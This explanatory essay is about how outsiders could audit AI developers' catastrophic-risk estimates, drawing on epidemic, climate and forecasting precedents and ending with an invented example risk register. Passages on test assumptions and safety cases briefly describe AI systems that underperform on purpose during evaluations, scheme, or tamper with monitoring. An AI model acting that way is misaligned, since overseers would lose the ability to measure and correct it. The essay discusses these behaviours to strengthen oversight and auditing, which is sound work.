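Someone with no special access can test an argument thoroughly if its authors publish a model that others can run. This happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon surpasses humans. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who later co-wrote METR's reviews, had built a simulation to forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers, and its code was public. The simulation did not estimate the probability of harm.

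In June 2025 the blogger titotal posted a long critique of the simulation. One of its main targets was a structural assumption about "time horizons", the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

Under that assumption, even an infinite number of doublings takes a finite time. If the first doubling takes five months, the total is 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, which adds up to 50 months. The starting point then has little effect on the forecast. Ten doublings take about 33 months and 20 take about 44, so an AI system that starts with a time horizon 1,000 times shorter, and needs ten more doublings, would reach the same time horizon only 11 months later. If every doubling took five months, the delay would be 50 months.

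The critic ran the model with absurdly short starting horizons, and the forecast changed much less than a reader might expect. The critic also pointed out places where the code did not match the written description, and questioned the model's assumption about how much AI would speed up research along the way.

Lifland replied publicly, accepted that some of the criticisms had identified mistakes, and revised the model. He defended the accelerating curve as a reasonable possibility, arguing that a system that can handle tasks of any length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, which a trend with steady doublings would never reach. Titotal thought this argument was too weak to justify a curve that affected the forecast so much. Both could use the code to see how much the forecast depended on the curve, but not to determine which of them was right.

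In December 2025 the group behind *AI 2027* released a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. The group attributed most of the change to assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. Readers could therefore see which assumption had moved the forecast and by roughly how much, though the later date is not necessarily more accurate and titotal's critique was not the only reason for the new model. METR's reviewers could not calculate how changing an assumption would affect Anthropic's "very low" estimate, because Anthropic had not published a model that turned the survey's answers into a risk estimate.

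## Does opening the reasoning improve estimates, or only make them more convincing?

Critics found mistakes in the *AI 2027* simulation because they could run it. Epidemiologists and economists have opened more influential models to outsiders, and psychologists have tested how people behave when they have to explain their reasoning or disclose their interests. This evidence supports the idea that openness helps people find errors and locate disagreements, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that people reason better when they know they must publish their reasoning.

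### An epidemic model that others could run

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which forecast British deaths from COVID-19 under different restrictions. The forecasts helped persuade the government to try to suppress the virus. They came from CovidSim, a simulation of individual people and their contacts at home, school and work. The team did not release its code immediately, according to the University of Cambridge.

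Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* describes how Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, ran the code after the release and reproduced Report 9's results. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so his check did not show that the results were right.

Researchers in Edinburgh ran their own calculations with CovidSim's code. According to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, they found that CovidSim had produced good forecasts. But *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* reports that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if the modelers had started with a higher value of R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune.

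In 2021 a group led from the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science published a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, which had 940 parameters. The group varied 60 of them, chosen partly on the Imperial team's advice, and kept the 19 that mattered most for the final analysis. It ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three parameters explained about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before patients isolate.

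Many of the other 880 parameters, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 forecasts. But the group did not test the rest, so its finding that few parameters mattered depends partly on good advice from the model's developers.

The analysis also showed how much uncertainty a single forecast had left out. In one scenario, the original run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model could reach that number in under 200 days once reasonable uncertainty about the inputs was included. Even the wider range of results did not capture Britain's recorded deaths well, and the group concluded that analysts also had to examine the model's structure and the scenarios.

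Outsiders learned a lot about CovidSim this way, but too late to affect the first lockdown, which began a week after Report 9. Within months, they could also compare its forecasts with actual deaths. Critics of an AI risk estimate could rerun a model and find its most important inputs, but they could not check its forecasts against outcomes, which is how CovidSim's largest errors were revealed.

Rerunning the calculations would still be worthwhile. When researchers checked recent studies from 12 leading economics and political science journals, they found coding errors in about a quarter. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer in AI risk models.

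### A climate dispute about one number

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for deep and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist, favored modest cuts at first and larger ones later. He had published DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, and Stern's team had published its main economic assumptions, so Nordhaus could try Stern's values in DICE.

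The two disagreed most about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model marks down future costs and benefits. Both used the same formula:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, δ is the markdown on people's welfare merely because it comes later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern's values gave a rate of 0.1% + 1 × 1.3%, or 1.4%, while Nordhaus's gave roughly 1.5% + 2 × 2%, or 5.5%. Preventing $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate, but less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's.

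In 2007 Nordhaus published three runs of DICE that differed only in δ and η. The last column shows the best carbon price for 2015 in each run.

| Values used | δ | η | Price per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 3 | $36 |

Changing two numbers in one formula raised the price tenfold. Stern argued that it was wrong to give people less weight because they are born later, so he set δ close to zero. But in the third run, someone who agrees with him about that, and also cares strongly about inequality, ends up with almost the same price as Nordhaus, because future people will probably be richer than we are.

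This did not settle the dispute. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments, and Stern thought it was an ethical choice that markets could not make. No run of DICE could show which was right. A third economist, Martin Weitzman, argued that both had paid too little attention to the small chance of a climate catastrophe, an objection to the models' structure. Specialists' opinions later proved closer than the dispute suggested. In a survey of about 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median long-run discount rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable.

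An open model of AI risk could separate values from facts in the same way. Two people might agree on the chance of a catastrophe and disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medical progress. But Stern and Nordhaus could compare their results so neatly because they shared a formula. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about whether to multiply the probabilities of six premises, and putting one man's inputs into the other's model would not have settled that question.

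### Accountable for reasons or for results

CovidSim and DICE show what critics can do with published reasoning. Publication might also improve an estimate before critics see it, if authors think harder when they expect to explain themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on this and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

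Accountability helps mainly when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. They then tend to anticipate objections. People who know what the audience thinks often shift toward its opinion, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Tetlock told Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects how people decide, but not always for the better.

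Most of this research used students in laboratories. *Accountability and the quality of regulatory judgment processes* (2022) tested professional regulators as well, using incomplete and conflicting information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall of the facts and kept them from giving too much weight to what they had read last.

These findings make the timing of an AI developer's risk report important. A company that writes the report after deciding to release a model is much like a person defending a commitment they have already made. Accountability is more likely to help if the company has to submit its reasoning to unfamiliar reviewers before it decides.

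The largest relevant experiment is less favorable. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to one of three systems. All received the same training and faced up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was judged only on accuracy, a second only on the quality of its process, and a third half on each.

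Half of the process score came from ratings by other trained forecasters, who judged how useful each written explanation was. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
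|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

These scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5 on yes-or-no questions. The group judged only on its process therefore did better than chance but worse than the other two groups, and the gap grew during the tournament. When Chang and colleagues compared individual forecasters instead of group averages, the difference was barely significant on one measure and not significant on another.

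The same group wrote the most persuasive explanations, and readers benefited from them. Across all groups, 85% of the changes that readers made improved their forecasts, and the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. At that 85% rate, a thousand readings of the process group's explanations would lead to about 90 changes for the better and 16 for the worse, compared with about 70 and 12 for the accuracy group.

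In every group Chang and colleagues studied, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. But forecasters whose scores depended on good process were less accurate than the others, which should worry anyone who plans to grade risk reports with a checklist. These forecasters may have spent effort on looking thorough that the others spent on being accurate. Chang and colleagues could test only one process score, and they acknowledge that a different one might have worked better.

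The experiment supports grading AI developers on outcomes wherever there are any, such as the results of uplift studies, as well as on their explanations. It doesn't show that developers should stop explaining their estimates, because the tournament's questions resolved within months, unlike questions about AI catastrophe.

### Disclosures that made advice worse

People who estimate risks often have a stake in the answer, and a common remedy is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, some of the 147 students advised others on the value of coins in a jar. The advisers could examine each jar closely. The others saw it for about ten seconds, received one adviser's suggestion and then estimated the value, earning more if they were accurate. Some advisers were also paid more when that estimate was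 accurate, but others were paid more when it was too high.

In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Cain gives the averages. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Shared interests | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the error in the final estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

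Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. The people they advised moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions, a difference that could have been due to chance. Cain and colleagues propose that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have given a warning.

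In the third column, the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further off. Most students undervalued the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them toward the truth. Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people and local house prices, which participants could judge better. The advice again became more inflated. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, suggestions averaged about $204,000 when interests were aligned, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one.

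In 2019 Sah repeated the house-price experiment and found the same effect on advisers. As in the original, there was little or no evidence that disclosure changed the estimates of the people they advised. When Sah pooled the two studies, though, those people earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can build a reputation or when the people they mislead can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to recognize, because advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and often gave advice outside it. In the coin experiment, advisers had a wide range and could plausibly deny any bias. Cain is defending his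 own earlier work, but the distinction seems right, and it is useful for AI risk. A developer that has to give a source for each input has less room to distort its estimate than one that publishes a rating of "low", although it still has a lot of room when nobody has measured the input.

It is unclear whether readers discount conflicted sources enough. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30%. Experts reading real papers may react less. In an experiment reported by Lab Manager, most peer reviewers at a medical journal did not change their assessments after learning about authors' conflicts.

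In these studies people disclosed a motive, whereas a published causal model discloses reasoning. The equivalent in the coin experiment would have been a count of the coins, which the other person could check. The results are therefore a reason to be wary of disclaimers, such as a company's statement that it has a commercial interest in its conclusion, more than of published models. A list of limitations at the end of a risk report might have the same licensing effect on its authors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

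### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistake

Published reasoning is useful only if readers notice what is wrong with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw how it worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same model estimates.

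People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not make better use of its good predictions. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the workings corrected that price less than people who could not, even though the absurd effect of the bathrooms was visible to them. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment with lower prices.

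The likely cause was too much information. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. In the third, participants made their own predictions before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings became better at correcting its mistakes.

The participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars for a short task. METR's reviewers spent weeks looking for faults, and nothing in these experiments suggests that more information would have made them worse at finding them. The results apply better to journalists, legislators and busy officials. Authors can help these readers by marking the assumptions that are unusual or have the least evidence, and readers can protect themselves by writing down their own estimate first.

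### Four objections to publishing

Publication can give numbers more authority than they deserve. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* explains that its modelers did not draw random values for uncertain parameters because they thought the resulting ranges would look misleadingly precise. They compared scenarios instead and asked readers to treat the numbers as rough guides. In 1978, reviewers concluded that a famous American study of reactor accidents had greatly understated its uncertainty, even though it had published ranges.

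The best reply is that authors can round their results, show several scenarios and state which uncertainties the range leaves out. A company that writes "low" instead of giving a number may be just as overconfident, and is harder to correct. This reply is good enough for known uncertainties, but an honest range that allows for routes to harm nobody has thought of may be too wide to help with the decision.

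A more serious objection is that authors can adjust their assumptions until they get the answer they want. The invented company in the first section estimated a 3% risk to a water utility from 20 criminal groups and probabilities of 10%, 15% and 10%. With 15 groups and probabilities of 8%, 12% and 8%, the risk would have been 1.2%. With 25 groups and probabilities of 12%, 18% and 12%, it would have been 6.5%. No single change is larger than 25%, and a company could defend each one. A surprising choice wouldn't prove bad faith either, since Stern and Nordhaus both had principled reasons for values that led to a tenfold difference.

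Authors can reduce this suspicion by fixing their inputs before they calculate the result and by publishing a sensitivity analysis. Critics can also supply their own values. But a company could try many combinations of inputs in private, then announce the one it liked as its original choice. Publication alone doesn't adequately address this, because the published file would leave out the discarded versions.

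Very detailed reasoning can also protect its authors from scrutiny, because few people will read it. CovidSim's 940 parameters were public for months before anyone published a thorough analysis of them, and the analysis took thousands of runs on a supercomputer. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that extra complexity does little to help set policy and makes models harder for officials to understand.

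Authors can publish the full model for specialists, along with a short version that covers only the assumptions that matter most. For CovidSim, the short version might have covered three parameters and R0. This works if some specialists have the time and a reason to check that the short version is faithful to the full model. Everyone else has to trust those specialists, which is better than trusting the company if the specialists are independent of it.

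The remaining objection is that publication makes people less candid. An engineer who writes that a model has a 5% chance of helping to cause a mass killing creates evidence for a future lawsuit. The fear is reasonable. In experiments published in 2000, the legal scholar Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had analyzed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before deciding against it. Companies may respond by using vague words, moving the discussion to unrecorded conversations, or not making an estimate.

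Legislators can require companies to make the estimate and can protect honest mistakes. California's SB 53 offers some protection by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith, and that were reasonable in the circumstances, from its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the exemption covers only that ban, so the same estimate could still hurt the company in a private lawsuit. Broader immunity would encourage candor but would also protect companies that knew about a serious risk and accepted it too readily. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid some of the publicity, though a court might still order their release. None of these measures fully solves the problem, which is worst for the highest estimates, the ones the public has most reason to see.

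## What would outsiders need in order to audit an estimate?

To audit a risk estimate, an outsider has to check that the calculation is correct, evidence supports the inputs, the model's structure is sensible, and the facts the authors report are true. The authors have to provide something different for each check.

### Four tasks

To check the arithmetic, an outsider needs to be able to run the exact version of the model that produced the published figure, with the same settings. That was enough for Eglen to reproduce CovidSim's results without judging the epidemiology.

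To check the inputs, an outsider needs the source of each value. If experts supplied a value, the outsider also needs the question and each expert's answer. Without the question sheet, nobody could have discovered that simulated experts had misread SaferAI's question about ransoms.

To check a model's structure, outsiders need to be free to build a rival model, which requires permission to reuse the original and access to its raw inputs. Jackson and colleagues expect AI risk modeling to need several competing models. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank three defenses in the same order, and a government choosing among the defenses needs only the ranking. If the rankings also differ, modelers can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

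Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can calculate such weights for AI catastrophes, so anyone who averages rival models should also publish each model's result.

Rival modelers can also link inputs that the original model treats as independent. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware escape detection. But the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 pairs with ten.

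Outsiders need access to the company to check the facts behind an estimate. Suppose a company reports that 2 of 40 testers got past its safeguards when the true number was 8. Its spreadsheet will still run, its source for the figure will look sound, and every other model that uses the figure will have the same error.

### Publishing the assumptions behind the tests

Many facts in a developer's risk report are test results. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design a safer exercise to stand in for each, and try to get the model to succeed. If the model fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability.

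*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind this inference. Outside experts would review the justifications, and regulators could stop further development if the experts found them inadequate or if the tests revealed unacceptable danger.

Tests of an existing model rely on three main assumptions. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged how well a developer could justify each.

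| Assumption | For misuse by people | For an AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant route to harm | Possible, if evaluators can find every route that attackers could | Much harder, because the system may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the exercise would also fail at the real task | Possible, with enough knowledge of the field | Unclear how, because the system may not need the skill being tested |
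| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Possible, if testers have better access than attackers will have | Unclear how, because the system may underperform on purpose |

Forecasting the dangers of future models requires seven assumptions. Three are versions of those in the table. The other four are that certain warning signs must appear before a dangerous ability does, that the gap between the two is long enough for testers to react, that developers track everything that makes models more capable, and that they can make accurate forecasts from this information. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tracking might be feasible, but they saw no rigorous way to justify the assumptions about warning signs and the gap, and no track record to support the forecasts.

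One objection is that developers can't currently meet this condition, so a regulator who applied it strictly would have to halt work on more capable models even if every test result were reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence for high-risk systems. They think developers should still run the tests, but shouldn't use them to argue that a system is safe when the assumptions may be false.

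Someone who considers a halt too costly can still support the duty to publish. Developers may answer more honestly if admitting to a weak assumption doesn't automatically stop their work. But if the admission has no consequences, they have little reason to fix the weakness. A regulator could match its response to how much the risk estimate depends on the assumption, for example by requiring closer monitoring when the estimate depends on it slightly and delaying a release when it depends on it heavily.

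Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability", which is a demanding standard when an argument has many parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, the reader could be only 48% confident in the conclusion. A developer might be able to relax the requirement by supporting the same claim with several different arguments.

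### Recording assumptions and doubts

An assumption can become false after reviewers have accepted it. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a record of assumptions, which would help modelers notice when this happens. Its maintainers could compare the entries with police and intelligence reports, incident databases, and logs of how people use the AI model. AI companies hold the usage logs, so an outside maintainer would need a right to see them, as well as the money and authority to act on what they contain.

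Reviewers of safety cases keep a similar record of doubts. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false. The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, want developers to quantify any risk they accept and explain why it is acceptable. DeepMind had identified several defeaters itself but had done neither for them.

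The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that part of a safety case fails. In one, they challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, so oversight that works for employees may not work for AI systems. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to work out their own routes to harm before reading the developer's list, because the list may narrow their thinking.

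A thorough review can produce more doubts than a developer can investigate at once. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking them by how likely each is to be right, how much it would reduce confidence in the conclusion, whether it would break the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve.

Every model simplifies, so some of its assumptions are deliberately false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers search for these simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. In SaferAI's cyberattack models, one such simplification is the assumption that defenders don't respond to attackers' use of AI. Under this proposal, the person who decides whether to release a system would also have to state which parts of the argument they don't understand,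 and whether that matters. The team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone.

### How closely auditors look

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, January 2026).

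| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months; safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
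| 4 | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's tests and examine how it made its decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January, the top two levels were not yet feasible.

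Even a level 4 audit wouldn't prove a risk estimate right, because auditors can confirm every reported fact and still overlook a missing route to harm. They can also examine the wrong system, such as a public model with good safeguards when the company's staff use another model with broader permissions and weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. They also want each conclusion to specify the model version and safeguards it applies to, and to lapse when these change significantly.

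### Who the auditors are

Companies still choose most of their own auditors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the findings may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

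Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies. They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap any one client's share at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees, but that would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, but these proposals would restrict how such organizations earn money.

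Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organization should both help a developer build a risk model and later audit it. Some suggested that developers produce the basic model and outsiders test or extend it using independent information. One research idea is to assign auditors at random so that a company can't pick a lenient one.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for all frontier AI companies to host several outside organizations. These organizations would keep full control over what they write and could report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. The chief executives of several companies had just promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments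 for Frontier AI* recommends that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. METR already has such an arrangement with Anthropic. Readers still need to know what the evaluators found, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies.

Auditors and developers may also need legal protection, known as a safe harbor. An AI company could sue over an unfavorable audit or suspend the account of a researcher who tests its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, and note that companies could promise this without waiting for a law. Jackson and colleagues consider a developer that reveals a dangerous scenario before anyone has a defense against it. Without protection, a developer in that position has a reason to keep quiet.

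### What can stay secret

An audit doesn't require everything to be made public. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing a risk model's broad findings widely, while reserving detailed scenarios, values and parts of the structure for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that information about the structure may often be more useful than exact values, which may be more sensitive. But without any values, the public can't tell which assumptions matter, so authors who withhold an exact figure should publish a range where that is safe.

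The same division can apply to tests. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, its Canadian counterpart proposes that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous biological or cyber data and working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

When developers redact evidence, Barrett and colleagues want them to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor confirm the public summary is fair and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. The auditor could also publish what the estimate would be without the hidden evidence. Readers lose little by not seeing the evidence if the estimate would rise from 0.02% to 0.03% without it, but if it would rise to 2%, they are relying almost entirely on the auditor.

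A company could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the complete document. Anyone who later obtains the document can recalculate the code, and a mismatch would show that the company had changed something. A matching code wouldn't show that the contents were true, or that the company hadn't prepared other versions.

### A register for "very low"

Suppose a company writes that the risk of its new AI model helping someone carry out a chemical attack that kills at least 100 people, within a year of release, is "very low". An auditor asks what this means. The company says it means below 0.1%, and that its own estimate is 0.02%:

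10 people who try × 2% chance that the model can give expert help × 5% chance of getting past the safeguards × 2% chance that the attack then works

The product is the expected number of attacks, which for numbers this small is nearly the same as the chance of at least one. All the evidence in the register below is invented.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would overturn it | Effect on the 0.02% estimate |
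|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten people will try | Police records of past plots | Medium (5 to 20 people) | Police or usage records showing many more attempts | 20 people would raise it to 0.04% |
| 2. There is a 2% chance that the model can give expert help | Ten novices used the model in a safe practical exercise, and all failed | Low (0.5% to 20%) | An outside team getting the model to guide a novice through the exercise | Certainty that it can help would raise it to 1% |
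| 3. Each person has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards | 2 of 40 hired testers succeeded | Medium (1% to 17%) | Someone posting a working method online | If everyone got past, it would be about 0.4% |
| 4. An attack then has a 2% chance of working | 1 of 50 past plots killed at least 100 people | Low (under 0.1% to 11%) | Evidence that plotters with expert help succeed more often | A 20% chance would raise it to about 0.2% |

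The risk may not be "very low" even by the company's own figures. If the chance in entry 2 were 20%, the top of the company's range, the risk would be 0.2%, twice the limit. An auditor could ask for better tests of the model's ability before anyone outside the company objects.

Suppose a toxicologist challenges entry 4. Most of the 50 past plotters had no training, but this entry applies only to people who have received expert help from the model. The toxicologist cites ten plots by trained chemists, two of which killed at least 100 people, and proposes a value of 20%, which would raise the estimate to about 0.2%. Because the toxicologist has given evidence against a specific entry and shown how the estimate would change, the company should answer that evidence rather than just repeat that its experts are confident.

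The company might refute the challenge by showing that both successful chemists had used an industrial laboratory, which the model can't provide. If it can't, it could accept the new value and withdraw "very low". It might then strengthen its safeguards until only 2% of people get past them, which would reduce the risk to 0.08%. To support that 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, it would need at least 149 testers to attempt to get past the safeguards, and all of them to fail.

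The company could also record the challenge as an unresolved doubt. If it thought there was a one-in-four chance that the toxicologist was right, its estimate would be 0.75 × 0.02% + 0.25 × 0.2%, or 0.065%. The estimate would exceed the limit if that chance were above about 44%, so the company would have to explain why it thought the chance was lower. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor document the company's response and how the auditor dealt with it. They would send disagreements that the two can't settle to a process such as arbitration.

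The toxicologist can't check whether the 40 testers in entry 3 faced the same safeguards that the company released, but an auditor with access to the test logs can. If the logs showed that the company had weakened a filter after the test, entry 3 would lapse and the company would have to run a new test. The auditor could announce this without revealing how the two successful testers got past the safeguards.
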